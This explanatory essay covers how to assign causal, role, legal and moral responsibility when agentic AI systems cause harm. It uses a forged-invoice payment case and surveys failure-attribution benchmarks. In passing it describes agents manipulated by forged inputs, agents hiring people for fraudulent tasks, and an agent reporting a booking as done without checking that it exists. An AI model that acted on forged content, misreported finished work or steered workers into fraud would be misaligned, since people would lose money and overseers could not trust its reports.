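# Dividing Agentic AI Systems into Agents, Messages, Environment and Humans to Assign Responsibility

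## Agentic systems and the senses of responsibility

An agentic AI system consists of one or more AI agents working towards a goal, the messages that pass between them, the software and physical things they act on, and the humans who build, run or use the system or are affected by it. Companies use such systems to write software, answer customers and make payments. When a system causes harm, an engineer can examine what each part contributed. The injured party, however, usually wants a person or an organisation to answer for the harm. Identifying who must answer takes several steps beyond the engineer's findings, and people often skip them because the word "responsible" can mean either contributing to harm or having to answer for it.

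### Models, harnesses, tools and agents

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that the model draws its output tokens, which are short pieces of text, at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. It also points out that the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change during use, so the model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. An investigator who repeats a failed run may therefore see it succeed, and anything an agent "remembers" from last week is stored in the software around the model.

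That software is the harness. A model alone cannot send an email or move money. It can only write a request to use a tool, which the harness then carries out. A tool is a program or service that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a file editor or a bank's payment interface. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the harness as running a loop in which it feeds the model the current state of the task, finds any tool request in the model's text, executes it, and returns the result, until the task counts as complete. The harness also stores memory between sessions and enforces permissions, for instance by requiring a human's approval for certain commands.

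An agent is a model plus a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses this definition, which became popular among engineers only in early 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) notes that "harness" still sometimes means the whole product and sometimes the apparatus for testing it, and proposes a stricter definition. Under this definition, a harness must have a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; some management of what text the model sees; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. The last condition matters for responsibility because somebody has to decide what the control forbids.

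The distinction between model and agent matters in practice. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The exact ratio means little with so few tasks, but the model was the same both times, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to "the AI". *Spec-Driven Development* adds that companies now train leading models with particular harnesses, so each has partly shaped the other, which blurs the distinction somewhat.

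Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the less its instructions specify how to reach the goal, the more directly it affects the world without a human in between, the more it behaves as if it had a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. For example, a system that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review is more agentic than a search engine, which leaves its user to choose the queries and read the papers. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but they insist that using it does not shift moral responsibility away from humans. They compare the humans behind a system to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

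### A forged invoice

An invented case illustrates these terms. A firm uses two agents, a reader and a payment agent, to pay its suppliers. A forged invoice arrives that looks like one from a regular supplier. The reader agent extracts the bank details and sends them in a message to the payment agent, which uses the bank's software to order a transfer of 40,000 dollars. The transfer needs a clerk's approval. The clerk approves it without reading it, and the money goes to the forger.

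This example includes all four parts of an agentic system. The reader agent is one of the agents, the note with the bank details is a message, the bank's software is part of the environment, and the clerk is one of the humans. Such a system can be divided in other ways, and even this division is unclear in places, since the forged invoice could count as a message or as part of the environment. The humans also include parties who never saw this payment, such as the developer that built the agents and the firm itself as the deployer, which put the system to work and set its permissions. The clerk is the overseer, whose job is to approve, watch or stop what the system does.

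An investigator would begin with the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, actions and results in the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The trace of the forged-invoice run might look flawless, with each agent reporting success, even though the supplier has not been paid.

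### Four senses of "responsible"

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) analyse the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" term by term. The actor may be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence may be something an AI system did or failed to do, a human decision, act or omission, or a consequence such as a death or a financial loss. They adapt four senses of "is responsible for" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal, role, legal and moral.

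Causal responsibility means having helped to bring the outcome about. Being one cause among many is enough, and things that are not actors, such as storms, can be causes too. The usual but-for test is whether the outcome would have occurred without a given act. The 40,000 dollars would not have been transferred if any one of the clerk's approval, the payment agent's order and the forgery had been missing. The test fails when causes duplicate each other. If two clerks had approved the transfer and one approval was enough, the money would still have gone if either clerk had refused, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest the NESS condition, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The payment order and the first clerk's approval would have been sufficient together, but not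 without the approval, so the first clerk is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second clerk. Neither test can be used to determine which cause mattered most.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. An AI system can have tasks but not duties. The reader agent's task was to extract bank details. It is unclear whether anyone had the job of checking that the invoice was genuine, though the clerk seems the obvious candidate. Human checkpoints of this kind are standard advice. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement, recommends them as a way of making humans "meaningfully accountable" for agents. But Porter and colleagues hold that a role is fair only if it is clear, suits its context, is achievable with the support available, and does not conflict with the person's other duties. If the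 firm told its clerk to check every payment but set a quota that left five seconds for each, the role would be unfair because the checks would not be achievable and would conflict with the quota.

Legal responsibility, or liability, means that the law can punish an actor or make it pay. Institutions can be liable because the law treats them as persons, but no legal system treats AI systems this way. Criminal liability normally requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (intention, knowledge or recklessness). In English-speaking countries, the most common route to civil liability is negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The forger easily meets the conditions for criminal liability but may never be found. Whether the loss then stays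 with the firm or passes to the developer or the bank depends on duties and contracts that are not included in the facts given.

Moral responsibility has two grades, attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to an actor if it came from the actor's voluntary agency, which makes it reasonable to ask for the actor's reasons. The actor is accountable for that outcome, and deserves resentment or blame, if it also violated a moral duty or fell short of the care that people owe one another. For example, one can ask the clerk why the invoice went unread, but whether the clerk deserves blame depends on the answer.

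Porter and colleagues also exclude AI systems from this sense, on the grounds that they are not voluntary actors and "cannot choose not to act as they do". This is more an assumption of their framework than a result of it. Other philosophers exclude AI systems on the grounds that they lack sentience, consciousness or understanding, and Porter and colleagues describe this as the dominant view.

In this framework, causal responsibility is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility but sufficient for neither. People still confuse these senses. NHS England, which runs the English health service, even advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame.

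Porter and colleagues use a fictitious collision at sea to distinguish the senses of responsibility. A crewless cargo vessel loses contact with its remote operator and switches to autonomous operation. Poor maintenance has let salt build up on its cameras, the AI collision-avoidance system fails to identify another ship in time, and several of that ship's crew die. Porter and colleagues map the causes first, then add the roles, and then consider liability and blame. They assume that six parties have legal duties, including the communications provider, the vessel's owner and the maker of the sensors. The AI system's omission is the event closest to the collision, but the AI system is the only actor on the map that can be neither liable nor blameworthy.

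### Control and knowledge

For an outcome to be morally attributable to someone who helped cause it, Porter and colleagues require both control and knowledge. The person has control if they could in practice have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome. They have knowledge if they did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Someone under duress lacks control, and someone given a task that no human could perform in the time allowed may lack it too.

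The clerk did not know that the invoice was forged because the clerk had not read it, which is a poor excuse. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

The law applies the same ideas less consistently. In most crimes, knowledge matters as part of the guilty state of mind. Negligence law compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person doing the same job would have done, so the defendant's actual knowledge matters less. Some rules do not require the liable party to be at fault. A producer can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it was careful, and an employer may have to pay for a wrong that only its employee committed. A party can therefore owe money for an outcome without deserving blame for it, and someone who behaved badly may owe nothing.

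### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Assigning responsibility within organisations was difficult long before AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or everybody at once, distorts the idea of responsibility, and proposed judging each person separately by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. This approach rejects excuses such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because everyone in the office could say the same and no one would be responsible. In later work, Thompson concedes that the blame individuals deserve for their own mistakes can still add up to much less than the harm.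 His remedy is to appoint independent, well-informed overseers in advance to correct faults in how the organisation works, so that someone is answerable for the next failure.

The responsibility gap is the worry that sometimes nobody involved meets the conditions for being held responsible. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals specify what they will do and so transfer control to the operator, who is responsible for the results. If a candle explodes instead of burning, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails for machines that keep learning in use. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would have learned by then. Matthias argues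 that responsibility requires control and that nobody had enough of it, so blaming anyone would be unjust. He grants that some accidents have always been nobody's fault and that society shares their cost, but he worries that learning machines make such cases increasingly common. He thinks that giving up the machines is unrealistic and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge the gap. Theorists have since tried to prove when such gaps can and cannot arise.

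Matthias's argument only partly fits language-model agents. It depends on machines that keep learning after delivery, but a language model's parameters stay fixed in use. The harness provides some of this learning, because it stores memories and, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), may adapt the agent's behaviour to feedback. His claim that nobody can predict a neural network's future behaviour by reading its weights also still holds.

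Matthias's demand for foresight is more doubtful. He argues that knowing 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly guarantees nothing about a particular lift, and so does not help settle who is responsible. For Thompson, an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The reasonable-person standard in negligence law is closer to Thompson's, which narrows the responsibility gap considerably. Under Thompson's standard, nobody at the firm had to foresee this invoice, only that forgeries arrive and that an agent may pass on their contents. Whether anyone should have foreseen that, and could have acted on it, depends on what the developer had told the firm about forged documents, how many payments the clerk had to approve in an hour, and who decided that a single approval was enough for 40,000 dollars.

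## Where the lines between the parts are drawn

Published alternatives to dividing a system into agents, messages, environment and humans differ on where the system ends, whether memory belongs to an agent, and which humans to include. These differences affect role responsibility, because an investigator who finds a fault in one part tends to question whoever built or ran that part.

### Four published divisions

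*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) defines an agentic system as a collection of agents that interact with humans and an environment to fulfil goals. The agents have interfaces with humans, with each other and with the environment. The human sets the task, clarifies it and approves actions when required. The environment is everything outside the system, including computers, other people, other agents and other agentic systems. If a supplier used its own agent to send invoices, that agent would be part of the environment of the paying firm's system, as would the bank's software.

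Miehling and colleagues drew these lines to explain how simple agents can achieve more together than separately, not to assign responsibility, but one of their arguments is relevant to responsibility. When one agent breaks up a task and sets a goal for another, the pair has chosen some of its own goals. As the chain of such goals grows, the human's original instruction constrains later goals less, so it explains less of what the last agent did.

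In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) write a system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. They separate the model from the harness because the harness affects the results, as in the programming test with Claude Opus 4.5. The formula has no separate term for messages or additional agents. They count memory as part of the harness, and their list of what an evaluation should report also places subagents there.

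Zhu and Cai distinguish human roles more carefully than Miehling and colleagues do. U grants the objective and the authority to pursue it. An operator approves or monitors actions on U's behalf. Affected people are outside the system, because they can suffer its consequences without having delegated or operated anything. Zhu and Cai argue that they therefore need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. In the invoice case, the firm is U, the clerk is an operator, and the unpaid supplier is an affected party. A single category for humans would group the supplier with the clerk, although only the clerk could have stopped the payment.

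*Elements of agentic systems*, a reference page from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, lists three elements: components, design and capabilities. The components are each agent's language model, instructions, tools and memory. The design covers how agents connect, what each may access, and how people monitor them. The capabilities are the kinds of action the system can carry out on its own, such as running code or making payments. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) explain in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that they added capabilities to avoid writing separate rules for every tool. Many search tools allow the same action, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub allows many different ones, so such rules would be inconsistent and soon out of date.

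Khoo and colleagues use the elements to build a register of risks. Each risk must start from an element and involve one of three failures: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The forged invoice would go into the register as outside manipulation of the system's ability to make payments. Neither humans nor the environment is an element. This is reasonable for a checklist an organisation fills in about its own software, but it is a serious omission for anyone assigning responsibility, because the register would have no entry for an overworked clerk.

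### Burgess's promises

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts instead from his Promise Theory. The theory, now about twenty years old, treats a system as a set of independent actors, each of which announces what it intends to do for the others. A promise need not be spoken or even conscious. For example, the shape of a door handle counts as a promise that it will open the door. The basic rule is that no actor can make a promise on behalf of another.

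Burgess divides an AI agent into a coordinating wrapper, a language-model provider and a set of tools, each of which may have a different author and owner. He calls the wrapper "the AI agent", although it is roughly what engineers call the harness. He traces responsibility among the three parts using the Downstream Principle, which holds that whoever receives an offer decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that decision. For example, when one person throws a ball to another, the second person decides whether to catch it.

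In a typical run, the wrapper accepts a user's request and sends it to the model provider with a list of available tools. The provider accepts the prompt and returns text recommending an action. Even if the recommendation is inappropriate, the wrapper decides whether to carry it out. The tool decides whether to grant access and returns a result, which the wrapper can accept or reject. If the result is false, Burgess holds that the wrapper is responsible for rejecting it. Otherwise the wrapper passes the result back to the model provider and the loop continues.

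This is a useful way of finding causes, because it identifies every point at which something could have stopped the outcome. The reader agent could have rejected the invoice, the payment agent could have rejected the reader's note, and the clerk and the bank could have refused the transfer. The method is less useful for deciding who is responsible. A receiver can reject a false result only if it can tell that the result is false, and the reader's note matched the invoice exactly, with nothing to show that the account belonged to a forger. Software also cannot have duties, so the duty to reject false results must belong to the developer that could have built a check or to the firm that could have demanded one.

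Burgess partly accepts this, since he gives an agent's owner ultimate responsibility for it. But he also gives the wrapper "ultimate responsibility" for shielding the user from harm, and the user "final responsibility" for having used the system at all. He adds that a tool's terms and conditions transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs. He does not rank these claims, so two parties in a dispute could both cite him in support. He expects tracing responsibility to end more often in a compromise than in a single culprit, and he allows evidence of negligent operating policies to shift the balance. Where tracing becomes impractical, he suggests extending responsibility to the AI agent itself, which society might treat first as an artefact, then as a minor, and eventually as a responsible individual.

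### What the divisions share

None of the four schemes divides a system into exactly agents, messages, environment and humans, but these parts reflect what the schemes broadly have in common. All of them distinguish whatever selects actions from the tools it uses. Messages appear as an interface in Miehling and colleagues, as promises in Burgess, and as communication protocols in GovTech Singapore's list and in Zhu and Cai's discussion. Every scheme includes humans and a surrounding world except GovTech Singapore's, which extends only as far as the tools.

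The schemes also include tests for deciding which part something belongs to. Miehling and colleagues count something as an agent if it generates actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first condition, by reacting to temperature. They say a tool has no agency because something else must invoke it explicitly and with well-defined parameters. Like Chan and colleagues, they treat agency as a matter of degree, so the test gives clear answers only for things far from the middle of the range.

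Responsibility may not move when the work does. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility are located. A firm that lets its agent call an outside service has moved the interface boundary but may not have moved the accountability boundary.

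According to Hydari and Muzaffar, a firm can buy in work as a component if the output is easy to verify and contracts, insurance or professional rules allow responsibility for it to pass to someone else. If either condition fails, the firm should keep control of the evidence and sign-off. Their argument rests on illustrations from fields such as auditing and law, and nobody has yet tested it against data, but it fits the invoice case well. Anyone can check the bank details the reader agent copied against the invoice, but checking whether the invoice is genuine takes a telephone call to the supplier. The firm could therefore buy in the copying, with a warranty, but would still have to check for forgeries.

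### Shared memory

Suppose the reader agent had saved the forger's bank details in a file a month earlier, and the payment agent took them from there. GovTech Singapore would count the file as a component of an agent, and Zhu and Cai would count it as part of the harness. Either way, the questions go to the developer, which decided what the agents could store. But the file also carried information from one agent to another, as a message does, with a month's delay. If an investigator classes it as a message, the main question is why the payment agent could act on another agent's note without seeing its source, and the firm that connected the agents may have to answer it. If employees and other programs could also edit the file, it looks more like part of the environment, and the questions go to whoever ran the storage and decided who could write to it.

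A workable rule is to classify memory by who writes and reads it. Memory that only one agent writes and reads is part of that agent. An entry that one agent writes and another reads is a delayed message, and a store that outsiders can change is part of the environment. A single file can hold all three kinds of entry, so it makes sense to classify the entry that caused the problem rather than the whole file.

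Zhu and Cai also distinguish lasting memory from lasting permission. An entry such as "account approved by clerk" records a fact, but the payment agent may also treat it as authority for every later payment. If it does, the party to question is the one that let an old approval authorise new transfers, regardless of where the file was stored.

### A tool that is itself an agent

Now suppose the payment agent had first called an outside service to check the supplier. The way it made the call does not show whether the service is a tool or an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that one agent can call another as a tool, for example when a supervising agent gives a task to a specialist. The communication protocol does not reliably show the difference either. The Model Context Protocol connects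 AI applications to tools and data, while the Agent2Agent protocol passes tasks to remote agents whose internal workings are hidden, but a company can also offer an agent through the Model Context Protocol.

The better test is what the service does after receiving the call. If it looks up a company number in a register and returns the account on file, it is a tool. An investigator would ask the firm why it relied on that register, and turn to the provider only if the service did not work as advertised. If the service decides where to search, weighs what it finds and returns a verdict of "genuine", it meets the conditions for an agent much better. The provider then has to explain how its agent reached the verdict, and the firm has to explain why it let an outside agent make that judgement.

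The classification also affects whether Burgess's rule about false results is realistic. The payment agent could check a looked-up account number against another register, but it may have nothing to check a verdict against. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that checking an agent's work requires a record of its steps as well as its answer, because the steps can vary from run to run. A caller without that record cannot reasonably be expected to find the error.

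### Another firm's agent

Suppose instead that the false account number came from the real supplier's own agent, which an impostor had deceived. Miehling and colleagues would count that agent as part of the paying firm's environment, so the investigation would focus on why the paying firm's agents accepted a new account number from outside. If the investigator widens the boundary to include both firms' agents, the supplier also has to explain how an impostor changed its agent's messages.

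Each boundary suits a different purpose. A firm trying to prevent the next loss can change only its own agents, so it may as well draw the narrow boundary and treat all other agents as part of the environment. Someone deciding who bears the present loss needs the wide boundary, because the narrow one excludes a possible defendant before anyone has looked at the evidence. The wide boundary also makes the investigation harder. The 2026 paper *Agents of Chaos* finds that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility is "diffuse across owners, users, and system designers".

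IMDA advises deploying organisations to deal with this before anything goes wrong. They should set out in their contracts who has which obligations, and ask outside providers for disclosures, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If a provider cannot offer these, the organisation should consider restricting what the outside agent can access. Zhu and Cai want every handover to preserve the chain of authority from the principal (the person or institution that granted it) to whoever finally acts, and no one along the chain to receive more permission than the principal meant to give. A record of this chain would make the wide boundary usable, because each firm could see who had authorised the other's agent to act.

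### A person whom an agent hires

Agents can also hire people. According to Zhu and Cai, an agent can use the RentAHuman marketplace's interface to search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence of completion and release the payment. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta (2026) examined 303 tasks on the site and attributed 99 of them to the channels that software uses. This is a snapshot of one platform and doesn't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

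Suppose the payment agent had hired a worker to visit the supplier's office and confirm the new account, using the same kind of interface it uses for tools. The worker stayed at home and sent a false confirmation. If the investigator classes the worker as a tool, the confirmation is a false tool result, and the firm has to explain why its agent accepted it. If the investigator classes the worker as a human, the worker also has to answer for the lie. The worker clearly has agency, so the resemblance to a tool call should not decide the classification.

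Counting hired people among the humans can still be unfair to them. Mehta reports that workers cannot see whether their employer is a person or a program, and that they may perform legally risky tasks, such as creating fraudulent accounts, without payment or recourse. A worker who does not know the purpose of a task may not meet the knowledge condition for moral responsibility. Such a worker is also an affected party, in Zhu and Cai's sense, despite having carried out the act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a 2026 paper on agents that hire people for physical tasks, argues that the chain from user to agent to hired worker diffuses responsibility. Mehta's proposals include compulsory disclosure that a client is an agent and risk warnings on suspicious types of task. Both would give workers more of the knowledge they need before anyone can fairly blame them.

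### Parts and parties

In all of these cases, moving a line changed whom the investigator would question first. This happens because people treat a part as if it were a party. A part is a division of the system, whereas a party is a person or organisation that can be held responsible for an outcome, and the two rarely match. IMDA describes six roles in the agent supply chain: model developers, platform providers, system providers, tooling providers, deployers and end users. One organisation can have several of these roles, such as when it builds and deploys an agent. One agent may also combine a model from one company, a harness from another and instructions from a third.

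Assigning responsibility therefore requires two maps. The first places each component in a part, and the second links each component to the parties that made or controlled it. Formulas for dividing causal contribution give results for components, and the second map is needed to turn these into results for people and organisations. The table applies both maps to the original forged-invoice case, and also assumes that the developer licensed its language model from another company.

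| Component | Part | Parties, and what each controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Reader agent | Agents | Model company: the model. Developer: the harness. Firm: the agent's permissions |
| Payment agent | Agents | Model company: the model. Developer: the harness. Firm: the agent's permissions |
| Note with the bank details | Messages | Developer: what the note contained. Firm: whether one agent could act on another's note |
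| Forged invoice | Environment, or a message from outside | Forger: the document. Firm: which documents reached the reader agent |
| Bank's payment software | Environment | Bank: the software and its checks. Firm: the connection to it |
| Clerk's approval | Humans | Clerk: the decision. Firm: the clerk's workload and the number of approvals |

The firm appears in every row of the table because it had some control over every part. An investigator who looked only at the parts might find a small fault in each and conclude that responsibility was widely spread, overlooking the firm's control over all of them. The unclear status of the invoice matters less than it seemed to, because moving it from the environment to the messages changes the middle column but leaves the same parties in the right column. Those parties are listed only because they had some control over the component. Whether a party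 also had a duty, and failed in it, depends on its role and on the law.

The map to parties can also have gaps, especially inside an organisation. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the work that builds up when an organisation's decision rules move out of its formal systems and into an agent's instructions, where they have no official owner, version history or record of testing. For example, someone at the firm may have typed "one approval is enough for payments under 50,000 dollars" into the payment agent's instructions. The organisation remains responsible for decisions made under such a rule, but it may be unable to find out who wrote the rule or whether anyone with authority agreed to it.

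## The agents, and how a fault is traced to one of them

The payment agent includes both its model and any rule that an unknown employee typed into its instructions. If the agent pays a forger, the firm needs to know which of the two to change. The answer also determines whether to question the model company, the developer or someone inside the firm. These questions concern causal responsibility. Whether an agent itself could be legally or morally responsible is a separate and more disputed question.

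### What the model contributes and what the harness contributes

The model writes the requests, while the harness supplies the prompt, the memories and the permissions that determine which requests take effect. The same output can therefore be harmless in one harness and expensive in another. For example, two firms could use the same model, and in both it could generate a request to pay the forger. One firm's harness blocks the first payment to any new account until someone has telephoned the supplier. The other firm's harness passes the request to a busy clerk, who approves it. Only the second firm loses money, and the missing block is as much a cause of that loss as the model's request.

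Whether an agent made a mistake can depend on its assigned role. An agent assigned to copy bank details from an invoice has done its job if it copies a forger's details accurately. If the same model had been prompted to look for forged documents, the same output would be a failure.

A harness can also make the model's own work worse. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 1,319 school arithmetic problems. It solved 88.1% of them when it could reason in free text, but only 75.0% in a harness that made it write labelled steps and record which earlier steps each one relied on. The researchers wanted labelled steps because they make errors easier to trace, but the harness led to 173 more wrong answers. Anyone reading one of those answers would find a slip in the reasoning and naturally blame the model.

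Engineers can separate the model's contribution to a fault from the harness's by experiment. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that takes a recorded run back to a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the run continue. It can swap the model from that step onwards, edit the text the model sees, replace the result of a tool call, force a particular action, or have the same model decide again. If the payment agent still pays the forger with several other models in place, the choice of model probably made little difference. If the original model refuses once the harness also shows it the sender's email address, then the missing address, which the developer had decided to leave out, was a cause.

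Often either change alone would have been enough to prevent the loss. A more suspicious model might have refused even without the address, and the original model might have refused if given the address. The experiment then shows two ways to prevent the loss, but not which company was responsible for doing so. That depends on the companies' roles and contracts.

### The decisive step

Engineers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent that caused a run to fail and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. They work from the trace of the failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defined the task, and later researchers have adapted or disputed that definition.

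In their setting, exactly one agent acts at each step. Let τ be the trace, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t. Replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call the resulting trace τ′. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

which means that correcting it turns failure into success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts.

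This definition applies the but-for test to a single action and requires the answer to be an agent. In the invoice case, that rules out the clerk, the forger and the bank's software. A method built on this definition would have to choose between the reader agent and the payment agent, even if the main problem was the clerk's workload. Somebody would still have to decide separately whether the agents were the right part of the system to search.

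Choosing the earliest mistake is a convention, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They look for the point where failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. For example, the reader agent might get a digit of an account number wrong, and a checking agent, whose job is to compare the number with the invoice, might miss the error. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the reader agent, because correcting its mistake would have saved the run, whereas Chen and colleagues' rule selects the checking agent, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed.

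Both answers are reasonable, but they address different questions. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, adding a checking agent can move the fault away from the reader agent even if the reader agent behaves exactly as before. The rule therefore mixes role responsibility into what looks like a purely causal finding. A developer that wants to know which safeguard failed may prefer this rule, but someone deciding whether the reader agent's model was defective should not rely on it.

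### The Who&When results

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each a team of agents for a particular question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. The questions required work such as searching the web or reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault in each run. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion.

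The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. In one method, it read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. In a third, it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and reading step by step worked best for naming the step, with 14.2%. No single method achieved both figures, although the paper's abstract reads as if one did.

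Random guessing would name the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12% of the time, so the judge was much better than chance at naming agents and barely better at naming steps. Longer logs made the task harder. The automatically assembled teams produced logs of at most ten steps, while the Magentic-One logs had up to 130, and on the longest of these, accuracy at naming the step fell to nearly 0% for all three methods.

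### The right agent for the wrong reason

Given the whole log, GPT-4o identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in less than 9%. So in at least four fifths of the cases where it identified the right agent, it got the step wrong.

One explanation is that a run has far fewer agents than steps. In the Magentic-One logs, the web-browsing agent made the decisive mistake more often than any other agent, so a judge that always named it would often be right even if it ignored the log.

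Later steps can also look worse than the mistake that led to them. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and a series of failed attempts to recover followed. A failed attempt is easier to notice than a plausible click. A judge that blames a failed attempt by the same agent identifies the right agent but the wrong step.

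Sometimes the log does not contain enough information to be sure which agent caused the fault. The Who&When logs record what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the 184 runs, so a correct answer on one of those may be partly luck.

A judge may even find the right step by exploiting a pattern in the test set. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on the test sets they examined. This cannot be true of Who&When, where the decisive mistake comes on average about a third to halfway through the run. But the finding is a good reason to check how a simple rule would score on any other test set before trusting a high score there.

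An investigator who identifies the right agent but mistakes why it failed may question the wrong party. If the browsing agent failed because its model misread a link, the model company should explain the failure. If it failed because the harness let it retry indefinitely without asking for help, the developer should explain it.

Errors of this kind matter less over many runs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that made decisive mistakes most often. That is enough for a developer to decide which agent to improve, but not to settle a dispute between two companies over a single payment.

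### Newer results

Chen and colleagues' test set, TraceElephant, contains traces of 220 failed runs from three systems. Two of the systems, Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, are teams of agents. The third, SWE-Agent, is a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. The traces include what each component read, how it was set up, and what it wrote.

A judging agent that could search these full traces, and was given the correct answer to the task, named the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54% for components and 17% for steps. Letting the judging agent rerun parts of the failed run raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3%. Among the models compared as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did relatively well, while Qwen3-32B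 and GPT-OSS-20B did worse.

Developers and deployers decide what a system records, so a company that keeps its agents' outputs but not their inputs makes its own part in a failure harder to find.

Two methods published in October 2026 use the numbers that an open-weight model computes internally as it reads the log, rather than asking a model for a verdict. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds these numbers from Qwen3.5-27B into a small network trained on about 2,500 other runs to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the original mistake. SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller models such as Qwen3.5-9B. It gives each step an error score, then adds part of the later steps' scores to the earlier steps they drew on, to correct for downstream contamination. This correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the automatically assembled teams in Who&When, but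 by less than half a percentage point on another test set.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method named the right step. Where researchers tested a method both with and without the correct answer to the task, the table shows the result without the answer.

| Method and model | Tested by | Who&When, assembled teams | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
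|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Jin and colleagues | 16.4 | 5.8 | 12.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | Zhang and colleagues | 15.3 | 8.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | Jin and colleagues | 32.0 | 19.0 | 29.4 | 15.9 |
| Judging agent with full traces | Chen and colleagues | – | – | 24.7 | 26.4 |
| ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | Jin and colleagues | 45.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

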